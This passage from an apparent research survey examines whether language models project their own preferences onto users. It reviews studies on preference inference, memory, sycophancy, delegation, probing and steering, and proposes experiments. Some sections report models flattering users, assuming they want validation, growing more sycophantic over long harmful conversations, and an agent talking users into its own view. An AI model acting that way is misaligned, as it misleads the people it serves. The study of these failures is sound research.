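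When the prompt described the audience in detail, including age, education and personality, GPT-4.1's simulated choices differed significantly from the real ones in 44 per cent of tasks. Without any description, they differed significantly in 46 per cent, and the simulated preferences were much the same.

The model may have ignored what it knew about the people, but that would be correct if age and personality are poor predictors of which page layout someone likes. Finding out would require checking whether the real participants' choices depended on these traits, which a comparison of whole audiences can't show.

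The way the researchers asked mattered far more. They measured variety on a scale from 0, where everyone picks the same design, to 1, where choices are evenly spread. Real participants averaged 0.86. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.93 when it answered for a whole group, which is slightly too varied, but only 0.28 when it played one participant at a time, which is far too uniform.

The model's answers reflect differences in taste when it predicts for a group, but mostly not when it predicts for individuals. This is not necessarily an error, because if 60 per cent of people like the first design and nothing distinguishes the participants, the first design is the best guess for each of them. The same uniform answers can therefore come from good forecasting, from defaulting to a popular choice, or from projecting the model's own preference onto others. Kuric and colleagues did not record which design GPT-4.1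 would have picked for itself, which would have made it possible to check whether its wrong guesses tended to match its own favourite.

### Does Dawes's defence cover a model?

A student's choice is evidence about what other students prefer because the student is one of them, just as a blue chip drawn from an urn is evidence about the other chips in it. A language model does not belong to the population whose preferences it predicts, and its own preferences come from training, so they are not evidence about that population in the same way.

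A model's own preferences can be evidence of a group's preferences even if the model isn't a member of the group. Dawes (1999) bases this inference on a positive correlation between how common something is and what individuals do. Training can create such a correlation because human raters help shape the model's preferences. A preference that reflects thousands of ratings could even be better evidence of what people prefer than one person's choice.

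How well a model's own preferences predict other people's depends on the model and the question. Where people largely agreed, the larger models in Taubenfeld and colleagues' experiment usually recommended what people preferred, while small models often did little better than chance. A small model's preferences are therefore weak evidence of what other people prefer. Where people are evenly divided, a model with a strong preference will misjudge them if it assumes they share it. Agreement among ten models is also weaker evidence than ten independent judgments, since the models may have learned from much the same text and similar ratings.

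A model that uses its own preference to estimate other people's may also count the same evidence twice, because it has already learned a great deal about people from its training text. Someone with knowledge worth 1,000 cases should let their own choice shift an estimate by only a tenth of a percentage point. The model's preference deserves more weight only if it carries information that the text lacks. This is plausible for answer styles, because raters show which answers they like without writing about it, but much less plausible for supermarket commercials.

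Dawes's defence therefore applies to a model only where someone has shown that its choices track those of the people it is predicting, and even then the model can project too much. Krueger and Clement's measure can detect this. The tester would record the model's own choice on many items, ask it in separate sessions how many people would choose each option, and subtract the true shares from its estimates. If the model tends to overestimate how many people choose the options it picks itself, it is projecting more than the evidence justifies. A tester could start with the dilemmas from Taubenfeld and colleagues, who have published the human choices. Each dilemma has answers from only ten people, so its shares are rough, but the sampling errors should largely cancel out over 2,262 dilemmas.

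## How assistants misread the preferences of the people they serve

Assistants often have information about the people they serve, such as which flight someone chose last time or which reminder annoyed them. Several studies have measured how well models use this information, and many of the errors they found happened because the model missed or ignored some of it. Some of the errors could also be projection, but these studies can't show that because none of them asked the model what it would choose for itself.

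### Learning from what people choose

The five-round flight task that Tsvilodub and colleagues used comes from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). Qiu, Sha and colleagues simulated 624 users, one for each possible combination of likes and dislikes. After each round, the model chose one flight from each of 100 new sets of three. The table shows how often it picked the flight the user would have picked. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

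| Who recommended the flights | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People (for 48 of the users) | 39% | 47% |
| An ideal assistant that follows Bayes' rule | 58% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on users' true choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to imitate the ideal assistant | 57% | 76% |

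Most untrained models barely improved after the first round, and asking them to reason step by step or giving them 30 rounds made no meaningful difference. Training them to imitate the ideal assistant on flights did help, and it also made them better at recommending hotels and products. The users' choices therefore contained enough information to make better recommendations, but the untrained models had failed to use it. People also fell far short of the ideal, so a low score isn't evidence of a problem specific to models.

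According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often assume, for example, that everyone wants the cheapest option. This assumption would produce scores close to chance, because the simulated users are as likely to want an expensive flight as a cheap one. It is a sensible first guess for real travellers, who mostly prefer cheap flights, but a model should drop it when a user keeps choosing expensive ones.

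A model that recommends the cheapest flight to everyone seems to be assuming that each user wants what most people want, though it might be projecting its own preference if it would also choose the cheapest flight for itself. Asking the model to book its own flight would help distinguish these explanations. If it chose the shortest flight for itself but kept recommending the cheapest to everyone else, projection could not explain the error.

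Tsvilodub and colleagues found that both trained versions of Gemma made more mistakes when the ideal assistant was unsure. This doesn't rule out projection, because a model's own preferences would also have the most influence when the evidence is weak.

A model can also infer the wrong preference from a choice if it ignores the circumstances. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a person who starts in a room where they can see an open Chinese restaurant. They walk on until they see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then turn back and eat Chinese food, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. Someone who liked Chinese food best would have had no reason to walk on. The person most likely prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican.

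GPT-4o had to divide its confidence among 20 possible explanations, and it gave the right one only 1.2 per cent, when an even split would have given it 5 per cent. ReAct and Reflexion, two prompting methods that make a model reason in repeated steps, did little better or worse (3.7 and 0.3 per cent). They made the model more confident that the person liked Chinese food best, as if only the last choice mattered.

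Gelpí and colleagues then split the problem into steps. GPT-4o estimated how likely each move would be under each explanation, and a program combined these estimates using Bayes' rule. The right explanation now received a probability of 48.4 per cent. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, that explanation correctly received only 0.3 per cent.

In a second scenario, Carol wants to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's birthday and has seen Alice choose four meals. Three of these were not Alice's favourite foods, and she chose them because of illness or because little else was available. When asked directly, GPT-4o gave 62.2 per cent of its confidence to explanations in which Alice likes plain or comfort food, and 4.7 per cent to her true tastes for Thai and Indian food. With the step-by-step method, it gave her true tastes 37.1 per cent.

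The two-year-olds in Ma and Xu's experiment took into account what else a person could have chosen. GPT-4o's errors look like a failure to use such evidence. Nobody recorded which restaurant GPT-4o would have picked for itself, but Gelpí and colleagues tested ten different routes, so a partial check is possible. If a model's wrong answers named the same restaurant on every route, a fixed favourite or a popular default would be a more likely explanation for the errors.

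### Losing track of what people said

Users also reveal preferences in conversation, and a model can lose track of even those stated outright. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* placed unrelated exchanges between a user's stated preference and a later request. The table shows how often three models from 2024 respected the preference when the user asked about restaurants for a trip. The reminder was a single sentence telling the model to consider the user's stated preferences.

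| Model | 10 exchanges | 10, with a reminder | 300 exchanges | 300, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten exchanges, Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly always followed the preference when given the reminder, so without it the model had access to the information but did not use it. After 300 exchanges the reminder no longer helped, probably because the model could not find the preference in so much text.

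A second model sorted the errors of two of the tested models into four types. Without a reminder, most replies showed no awareness of the preference. With reminders and other aids, this error became less common, but the models more often invented a preference or acknowledged the real one and then recommended something that went against it. This last error is another case of a model stating a preference but not acting on it.

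The reminder helps to locate the fault, but it might correct a popular default just as well as projection.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring what models fall back on. It studied preferences about how an assistant should help, such as how much it should explain and whether it should ask before acting. GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models each served four simulated users over 99 sessions, covering four months of the users' lives. The users never stated these preferences outright, but they reacted when the assistant got them wrong.

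The researchers based the users on characters from two television comedies and then changed their names and workplaces, a sensible precaution against memorisation. Given the character's identity, a model could predict 53.2 per cent of the preferences without any interaction, compared with 46.4 per cent from the disguised profile and 45.2 per cent by guessing.

Models with no memory of earlier sessions chose the right setting 49.6 per cent of the time. Three memory systems that search past conversations for relevant passages did no better. A running file of notes, which the model read in full, raised the average to 59.2 per cent. The models almost always selected the right setting when the researchers told them what it was.

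The search systems did badly because they retrieved the wrong information. A relevant preference reached the model in only 7 of 334 sampled decisions with these systems, compared with 60 of 111 decisions with the notes file. One user had objected to a reminder the assistant sent unprompted. A search system later retrieved the reminder but not the objection, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly chose to keep contacting the user often.

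With notes, models instead gave known preferences too much weight, like the model that sent the coffee drinker to another shop. The same user wanted to handle one task at a time in personal conversations but to have related tasks grouped at work. The notes recorded the first preference as a general rule, and three of the four models then applied it at work. Across all cases in which a user's preferences at work and at home differed, models with the notes got both right 14.4 per cent of the time, compared with 21.8 per cent without any memory.

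Li and colleagues defined a model's default as what it chose without any memory. In the tests of differing contexts and changed preferences, most of the wrong choices matched this default, as did all eight wrong choices that models made after learning the right setting. This is the closest any of these studies comes to evidence of projection. But a model might choose differently for itself than for an unknown user. The researchers could check this by asking each model how it would want an assistant to treat it.

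Models sometimes kept to their habits even after selecting the right setting. One user did not want to see the assistant's reasoning. A model called HY4-Preview selected "Hide", then added a section headed "Why that day:" that gave three reasons. For the five settings that models found hardest to carry out, such as being terse, only 60 per cent of replies after a correct selection were good enough, compared with 95 per cent for the other settings. These models had already selected the right preference, so the remaining fault lay in how they wrote their replies.

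### Reading users too favourably

Some preferences may also be harder for assistants to recognise because they seem less admirable. For *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 preferences that reflect the five personality traits psychologists use most: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Someone low in openness, for example, might prefer a familiar routine to a new experience.

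When asked to identify the trait behind a piece of text, the small model Gemma 3 4B was right 85.7 per cent of the time if the text was one of several possible answers to a question, but only 54.5 per cent if it was a user's statement of preference. In the users' statements, the model recognised every high trait but only 0 to 40 per cent of the low ones, depending on the trait.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to social desirability bias, the tendency to favour answers that make a person look good. They suggest that training on human ratings leads a model to treat low scores as faults and avoid ascribing them to users. An assistant with this bias might recommend an adventurous holiday to someone who has made clear she wants to return to the same quiet hotel.

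A simpler explanation is that the model tends to answer "high". A model that recognised every trait but always called it high would score 50 per cent, close to Gemma's 54.5. Gemma also recognised high neuroticism every time, even though it is not flattering.

Two other results fit social desirability better. Among the low traits, Gemma scored highest on low neuroticism, at 40 per cent, while the overall score implies an average of about 1 per cent on the other four. In another experiment, the model saw trait labels in place of the user's preferences and had to choose a suitable answer. It was right every time for users high in openness and never for users low in extraversion or agreeableness. But it was right only 7.5 per cent of the time for users high in neuroticism, which a tendency to favour "high" can't explain.

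Users' statements and possible answers may differ in how clearly they express a trait, which weakens the comparison between them. A better test would show the same sentence once as something a user said and once as an answer that nobody had chosen. Larger models would also need testing.

These results also don't show whether Gemma has a flattering view of users or projects its own traits onto them. A study that Zhao and colleagues cite found social desirability bias when models filled in personality questionnaires. If Gemma also describes itself as open and agreeable, it might be ascribing its own profile to users. A tester could give the model a different profile, for instance by training it to favour routine, and see whether it then recognised such preferences in users more often.

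GPT-5 also tended to describe people favourably in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026). It wrote descriptions of 12 people in Britain based on their survey answers. Their corrections often toned the descriptions down. One person wasn't sure they were as calm and emotionally stable as GPT-5 had said. But people may flatter themselves in surveys, so GPT-5 could have picked up the favourable tone from their answers.

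### Assuming that people want agreement

Users who ask whether they did something wrong may want an honest assessment or comfort. Cheng and colleagues found that models often assume such users seek validation. They also had one group of people imagine putting each question to an AI system and say what kind of support they would expect. Another group judged what the question's writer wanted from another person.

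For 48 implicit requests for reassurance, 94 per cent of the answers about human conversations named comfort or reassurance, compared with 58 per cent of the answers about AI. For 50 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the figures were 68 and 54 per cent. On average, the models rated how much users were seeking validation above 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. These ratings can't be compared directly with the percentages, but a further analysis also found that models assumed users wanted support more often than people expected support from AI.

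Cheng and colleagues think models learned this assumption from conversations between people. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since one group said what they would expect and the other said what the writer was seeking. In a further experiment, people judged messages labelled either simply as messages or as messages to an AI, and they again expected more practical help and information from the AI. Still, more than half of the answers about AI in both sets named comfort or reassurance. The assumption is therefore right for many users, but not for those who want a frank answer.

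This explains how mirroring might arise but doesn't show that it does, because Cheng and colleagues measured how readily models affirmed users without first recording the models' own preferences. A model that assumes a user wants agreement could praise her choice while still preferring another, which would be flattery rather than mirroring.

Long conversations may make both more likely. The researchers had models read eight real conversations, each with more than 500 exchanges, in which users had suffered severe psychological harm. As the conversations went on, GPT-4o and Gemini increasingly assumed that the user wanted support or was right, but Llama 70B did not. A test for mirroring should therefore ask for the model's own preference both early and late in a conversation. It should ask in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking models to state their assumptions can make their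 next reply more sycophantic.

### Deciding for the user

An assistant may have to choose for a user whose preferences don't settle the matter. Suppose a traveller ranks four activities in the order beach, museum, hike and market. One package offers the beach and the market, and another offers the museum and the hike. The ranking doesn't show which package she would prefer, because it leaves out how much more she likes one activity than another.

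*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B on such comparisons. All four almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held 20. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. Applied to music, the same rule would give someone her favourite song rather than 20 others she likes nearly as much.

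Changing the question format helped only some of the time. When the researchers added the option "there is not enough information to decide" to questions about incomplete rankings, Gemini recognised more of the unanswerable questions. Claude also began to choose that option when the ranking contained the answer.

In this error, the model fills a gap in the user's preferences with a rule she never chose. The models might also follow this rule when choosing for themselves, but nobody tested that. All four models used the same rule, so comparing them would not show whether they were projecting their own preferences onto the user or applying a shared default.

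Models differ more when they combine two people's preferences. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026), two people rate five options from 0 to 10 and a model recommends one for both. In one case, one person gives option C a 1 and the other gives it a 9, while both give option D a 4. Option C has the highest total, but option D is the best choice if the aim is to avoid leaving either person very dissatisfied.

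When nobody said who should decide between these aims, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended one option without asking in 93 to 98 per cent of cases. When the user said the decision was not the model's to make, the three models together recommended an option in one of 3,600 cases and asked in the rest. When the user left the decision to the model, all three always recommended an option.

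The models could therefore respect the user's authority once she claimed it, but they rarely raised the matter themselves. This is not clearly a fault, since she had asked for a recommendation and might have found a question annoying. Still, the recommendation can depend on which model she asks. With invented ratings and no instruction about who should decide, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the highest total 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with 43.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. All three models applied both rules perfectly when told which to use, so the difference was not due to poor arithmetic. Some of it was chance, because running the same prompt again changed Claude's choice in 20.4 per cent of cases.

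Du did not ask the models which rule they would want for a group they belonged to. Adding that question would make this a promising test of projection, because the models tend to favour different rules. A tester could then show each model a couple who have always chosen to avoid disappointing either partner, and see whether a model that favours the highest total still applies its own rule to them.

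Delegation can also change what the user prefers. In Fell's study, GPT-5 described each of 12 people. Each person then revised their description and tested an agent that used it to answer questions about household energy. Ten strongly agreed that the agent represented their preferences well. On a new set of questions, the agents matched some people closely and others poorly.

The agents' answers were more alike than the people's, and only the people chose neutral answers. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on slowing electric car charging during periods of low renewable power, the agent was in favour and the person against. All the agents ran on GPT-5, so their answers may have reflected its own view, but they may also have chosen the answer they judged reasonable or popular. Asking GPT-5 the same question without any personal description would be a first step towards distinguishing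 these explanations.

Some people preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. One person had supported giving poorer households a discount that depended on when they used electricity, because it might stop people from sitting in front of the television all day. The agent pointed out that some households would struggle to change their habits. The person agreed and praised it for capturing "everything that I would want", although the agent had contradicted what they had just said.

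People may have good reasons to change their minds, and many had no settled views on energy to begin with. But if a tester asks what the user wants only after the model has given its view, a model that persuades people will look like one that understands them. A model could wrongly assume a user shares its preference and then appear to have been right because she adopted it. The tester therefore has to record the user's preference both before and after the model gives its view.

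### One wrong answer and five follow-up questions

Suppose Ruth, who is 71, is planning a day in Porto. She tells an assistant that last year's coach tour bored her because it visited only one town a day, and that her favourite day was when she caught an early train and saw four towns before dinner. The assistant offers her a slow day with one museum and a long lunch, or a full day with eight stops. Ruth says her daughter recommends the slow day, which Ruth supposes would be sensible, and she asks which the assistant would pick. It says it would pick the slow day too, and that she would enjoy it most.

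The assistant may have projected its own preference for slow days, assumed that Ruth wants what most visitors want, or relied on a stereotype of older people. It may also have mirrored the preference Ruth seemed to express. Asking it to explain itself would not show which of these happened, because it could mention her age or the long lunch whatever the real cause. Asking each question in the table separately is more useful.

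| Follow-up question | Projection | Popular default | Stereotype | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation: which day would you pick for yourself? | Slow | Either | Either | Full, or no clear preference |
| In a new conversation: how many visitors in 100 would prefer the slow day? | Any number | Most of them | Any number | Any number |
| In a copy where Ruth is 26: which day would I enjoy most? | Slow | Slow | Full | Slow |
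| In a copy where Ruth leans towards the full day: which day would you pick for yourself? | Slow | Same as in a new conversation | Same as in a new conversation | Full |

Changing Ruth's age is the best check for stereotyping, because her age should matter little once she has described what she enjoys. Changing the option she leans towards is the best check for mirroring. That test has to ask what the assistant itself would choose, because a new remark from Ruth is also evidence about what she wants, and even a model that doesn't mirror should take it into account when recommending something to her.

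As with Grok and the trip to Iceland, the tester can use the first two questions to distinguish projection from the popular default only when their answers differ. If the assistant would pick the slow day for itself but estimates that only 40 visitors in 100 would, projection is the better explanation. If it estimates 80, the tester needs to ask about a different choice, such as one between two restaurants.

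A fifth question asks what last year's holiday showed about how Ruth likes to travel. If the assistant can't tell that she likes full days, it missed the evidence, and its other answers show only what it fell back on. If it answers correctly, the tester can ask for the recommendation again. An assistant that now suggests the full day had the information but needed a reminder to use it, like Gemini 1.5 Pro after ten exchanges in PrefEval. An assistant that knows she likes full days, still says she would enjoy the slow day most, and always picks the slow day for itself is much more likely to be projecting.

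## Looking for separate self and user preferences inside the model

A model can pass the conflict trials by picking the right hotel description for the retired engineer, whether or not it keeps her preference separate from its own. It might hold two records, plain prose for itself and ornate prose for her. It might hold only one, which changed from plain to ornate when she praised the garden description. Or it might hold no record of her taste and only copy from her earlier messages.

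More questions can narrow this down. For example, asking the model again what it would pick for itself would reveal the single record. But wrong answers are ambiguous too, because a model that writes plainly for the engineer may have failed to represent her taste, or represented it without using it. If researchers can find a representation of her preference inside the model, the first explanation becomes unlikely. If they can also change that representation and see which answers change, they can test whether the model's own preference depends on it.

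### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into units, roughly words, and represents each one as a list of thousands of numbers, called its activations. It recalculates these lists in a series of steps, called layers, before it predicts the next word.

A linear probe multiplies each number in such a list by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and that conversations with people who like ornate prose gave (3, 1) while those with people who like plain prose gave (1, 3). Weights of 1 and −1 would give totals of 2 for the first group and −2 for the second. Researchers find the weights from labelled examples and test the probe on new ones.

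Researchers can also push the activations in the direction defined by the weights, which is called steering. They replace **h** with **h** + α**w**, where **h** is the list of activations, **w** is the weights, and α sets the strength. With α at 2, (1, 3) becomes (3, 1), so the model continues as if the conversation were with someone who likes ornate prose. Researchers usually repeat the experiment with a random direction, to check that the answers don't change just because the activations were disturbed.

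### What Noor believes about the milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used probes to look for separate points of view in two small models. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. Each model was given the story and a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." One set of probes had to detect whether the statement was true from Noor's point of view, and another whether it was true from an all-knowing reader's.

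In Mistral-7B, probes on many attention heads detected the reader's view. Most heads gave no usable information about the character's view, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Some heads carried both views.

The researchers then steered the models towards activations that mark a statement as true for the character and false for the reader. The table shows how often the models correctly answered questions about the character's belief before and after steering.

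| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% → 85% | 33% → 66% | 31% → 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% → 63% | 47% → 74% | 37% → 38% |

Steering made Mistral much better at telling the two versions apart, but DeepSeek got both versions right only about as often as before. Steering seems mainly to have made DeepSeek more likely to answer as if the character had missed the change, whether or not she had. Random directions had little effect.

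Zhu and colleagues call these representations of the beliefs of "self and others", but the "self" is the all-knowing reader, who believes whatever is true in the story. A model can work out what is true there without having any view of its own. Preferences have no equivalent to this truth, because nothing in a story about the engineer makes plain prose the correct choice.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) later extended the method to models that also process video. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), representations of other people's beliefs improve with a model's size and with training to follow instructions. They also change when researchers alter irrelevant details of the prompt, while those of the reader's view stay fairly stable.

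### A slot and a switch

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for the mechanism that keeps a belief separate from the facts. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for small parts of the activations that would change the model's answer when copied from one text to another.

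One part of the model worked like a slot for the colour. A slot identified from answers about beliefs also controlled answers about reality, with 87 to 95 per cent of its usual effect, so the slot does not separate Anna's belief from reality. A different part, active where the question is asked, worked like a switch that selects whether the model reports the colour Anna believes or the real one. Copying in the belief switch always made the model report Anna's colour when it would otherwise have reported the real one. The switches for belief and reality were distinct, and using one in place of the other produced at most 28 per cent of the normal effect. The results held in three families of models.

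*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, found that models also use this arrangement for other contexts, including paintings, dreams and the past. None of the nine contexts it tested involved what someone wants. Models might plausibly handle "she would like" the same way, but nobody has shown that they do.

### One preference at a time

Researchers have found representations of a model's own preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* used two models' choices between pairs of tasks to estimate how much each model favoured each task, then trained probes to predict these preferences from the model's activations. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and measured preferences was 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. Steering Gemma towards one task and away from the other could move its rate of choosing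 the first from about 1 to 99 per cent. The same approach had no comparable effect on Qwen.

The probe also tracked preferences across personas. When Gemma played an evil persona, its preferences correlated slightly negatively with those of the default assistant (−0.15), yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of 0.24. This correlation is weak, but it suggests that different personas partly share a representation of what they favour. This complicates a test of projection, because if a model answers questions about the engineer by briefly playing her role, a probe for the model's own preferences may pick up hers.

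Other probes concern the user. Cheng and colleagues used 63 probes to detect models' assumptions about users. Several models scored each message for nine assumptions, and the probes learned to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models. Steering the Llama models towards assuming that users want emotional support made their replies more validating, while steering them towards assuming that users want information made their replies less validating. Steering had small and inconsistent effects on factual answers.

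The probe read Llama's activations, but many of the scores came from Gemini. The probe may therefore show only that Llama's activations encode the cues that lead Gemini to score a user as wanting comfort. Cheng and colleagues note that the result does not establish that each assumption has a unique internal state.

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tested something closer to a user's preference for one kind of reply over another. Users shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse, and wanted either recognition or criticism. The last part of the message was identical in both cases, and only an earlier remark, such as "I'm proud of this one", revealed which they wanted. In all six models, a probe identified the wish every time, even when the remarks were worded differently from those it was trained on. A classifier that only counted words did no better than guessing.

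Three of the models still respected the user's wish for recognition only 57 to 65 per cent of the time, and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. In the latter cases, the models had the information but did not act on it, like the assistants that stated a preference correctly and then ignored it. Steering raised the rate to between 85 and 98 per cent. The steering direction was nearly unrelated to the direction for offering feedback, which hints that the user's wish and the model's habit are separate. But Kwon did not measure what kind of reply the models preferred to give, so the habit may not be a preference.

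*CoSToM* (2026) describes another way to read desires. Researchers feed a dialogue to one copy of a model, transfer its activations to a second copy, and ask the second copy what the people in the dialogue believe, want, and intend. This method also leaves out the model's own preferences.

### A signal for agreement

The closest existing experiment measures the model's own position first and then has a user lean towards or away from it. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions on subjects from student debt to etiquette. They established each model's side with six forced choices. In new conversations, a user then stated a leaning and asked for help thinking the question through.

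Two other models scored each reply from −4 to 4, where positive scores favour the tested model's own position. If *a* is the score when the user agrees with the model and *b* is the score when the user disagrees, the model's own influence is (*a* + *b*)/2 and the user's influence is (*a* − *b*)/2. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra's position is that crowding the aisle as soon as a plane lands is unacceptable. Its replies scored 3.5 when the user agreed and 4 when the user disagreed, so its own influence was 3.75 and the user's was −0.25.

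On public policy, Ministral 14B did nearly the opposite, with an average own influence of 0.30 and a user influence of 3.04. A probe still identified which side Ministral had chosen for itself 88 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 53 per cent, even though its replies might suggest that it had no position or had adopted the user's.

The researchers then steered three models against their own side. Qwen3.8-27B's average reply moved from 1.29 to −1.76, and Ministral's replies also reversed, while Muse Glimmer's barely moved on the moral questions. The same steering changed almost nothing when the models had to argue for an assigned side. The models' positions therefore affected their advice but not the arguments they wrote on request.

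This is good evidence that a model can keep its own position while following the user's, but not that it represents two separate preferences, because the probe detects only whether the model agrees with the view under discussion. The same probe worked when the user asked for an argument without expressing a leaning, so the signal need not represent anything about the user. Advice that leans towards the model's side doesn't amount to projection, because a model can represent the user's view accurately and still argue against it.

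### An experiment with two probes

Apparently nobody has trained one probe for a model's own preference and another for its user's, and then checked whether the two can change independently. A tester could do this with the hotel descriptions.

Each trial would offer two descriptions and carry two labels, one for the description the model reliably picks for itself and one for the description the user's reactions favour. A probe trained only on trials where the labels match could read the user's preference and still appear to read the model's own. If it were trained only on trials where the labels differ, it could do the same by reading the user's preference and reversing it. If a share *m* of the trials have matching labels, the first shortcut is correct on *m* of them and the second on 1 − *m*, so both perform at chance only when half the trials match.

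If the model always favours plain prose, a probe for the model's own preference could also succeed just by recognising plain prose. To rule this out, the tester could train one version of the model to favour plain prose and another to favour ornate prose, and give both the same texts. A probe that reads the model's preference should give opposite answers for the two versions, which a classifier that sees only the text cannot do. The tester may need to train a new probe for each version, since the preference probe for Qwen did not carry over to a version trained to be a sadist.

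The tester should then try both probes on choices about subjects they weren't trained on, such as holiday plans. Pradhan and colleagues found that probes trained on some subjects worked on others, even though the best direction differed between subjects. The tester should therefore judge the probes by their accuracy on new subjects, not by whether the directions match.

The decisive step is to change one preference and check whether the other stays the same. Suppose the model favours plain prose, the engineer has clearly shown that she likes ornate prose, and a third description is full of jokes. The tester steers the model's own preference from plain prose to jokes, then separately steers its representation of her preference from ornate prose to jokes.

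| What the tester changes | Separate preferences | Projection | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own preference | Only its choice for itself changes | Its wrong answers about her move from plain prose to jokes | Its choice for itself may change |
| Its representation of her preference | Only its answers about her change | Its answers about her may change | Its choice for itself changes too |

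Steering towards jokes is more informative than steering towards ornate prose, because if the model already gives the engineer ornate prose, following a new preference for it would not visibly change the model's choice. The tester should also ask an unrelated question, such as which description mentions the swimming pool. If steering changes that answer too, it has probably just drawn the model's attention to the jokes.

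Some spillover is likely, so the tester needs to decide in advance how much to accept. Steele and colleagues set a limit of 30 per cent before testing their second and third families of models. If steering the model's own preference changed its choice for itself in 90 of 100 trials and its answers about the engineer in nine, the spillover would be 10 per cent.

A larger spillover could occur even if the model keeps the two preferences apart. The model may store "ornate" and "plain" in a shared slot and use a switch to select whose preference to report, as it does with Anna's cup. Changing the slot would then affect both answers. The tester should therefore intervene at the question as well as at the words that describe the styles.

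### Information the model may not use

A successful probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. For example, Steele and colleagues found that a probe at the word for the colour could tell with perfect accuracy whether it belonged to a belief or to reality, but the slot that controlled the answer did not distinguish the two at that word. The selection happened later, at the question.

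Removing a representation is one way to check whether the model needs it. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief switch from OLMo-2-7B, its correct answers about beliefs fell from 96 per cent to zero. But when Pradhan and colleagues removed the agreement signal, the advice stayed the same, even though pushing the signal the other way had reversed the advice. They suggest that the models store the signal in more than one place. So a model may still use information even if removing one representation of it changes nothing.

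Steering can also mislead. About half of Ministral's replies were garbled at full strength, so that result describes only the usable replies. At half strength, 96 per cent of replies were usable and shifted the same way, which is better evidence. Kwon first tried a direction at the layer where the probe worked best, but it did not produce the intended behaviour. A different kind of direction at a later layer did, so a tester who tried only the first would have wrongly concluded that the model could not use the information the probe had detected.

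All of these experiments need access to a model's activations, which companies do not offer for their leading assistants. Outside researchers can run the two-probe experiment on open models, but two models that behave alike may work differently inside. For example, Muse Glimmer and Claude Sonnet 5 both declined to take a side in about 88 per cent of their replies on public policy, but when Pradhan and colleagues forced them to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the questions and Sonnet on 4 per cent.

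## What a pass or a failure can show

Outside researchers have to judge the leading assistants by their answers and actions. A test score is stronger evidence when the test has higher construct validity, meaning that it better measures the ability it is meant to test. Validity is low if many models pass without the ability or many fail despite having it.

### Passing without the ability

A pass is evidence of an ability only to the extent that a model without it would have failed. Suppose that 95 per cent of models that keep track of people's tastes would hand Ayaka the broccoli she called delicious, and that 60 per cent of models that only look for the food mentioned nearest a word expressing pleasure would do the same. A pass would then favour tracking by about 1.6 to 1. A tester who thought both explanations equally likely beforehand should give tracking a probability of 61 per cent after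 a pass.

A more informative story might have Ayaka read the slogan on the broccoli packet aloud ("It's delicious!"), then push the broccoli away and finish the carrot. If 90 per cent of the models that track tastes choose the carrot, but only 10 per cent of those that match words do, a pass is nine times as likely from a model that tracks tastes as from one that matches words.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses a thought experiment to show why a test that works for children may not work for a machine. In the mirror test, a child with a red dot on its forehead shows that it recognises its reflection by touching the dot. A robot could pass if it were programmed to move its arm to its forehead whenever it saw a red dot. This would not show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children. Similarly,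 toddlers in the broccoli task could not rely on a sentence containing "delicious", as a language model might.

### What else can cause a failure

Some failures come from the question, like the one about Li Hua's weekend outing, which graduate students also disagreed about. Others come from the rules of the test. In Ackerman's game, for example, the best models were almost perfect when they were allowed to reason before moving.

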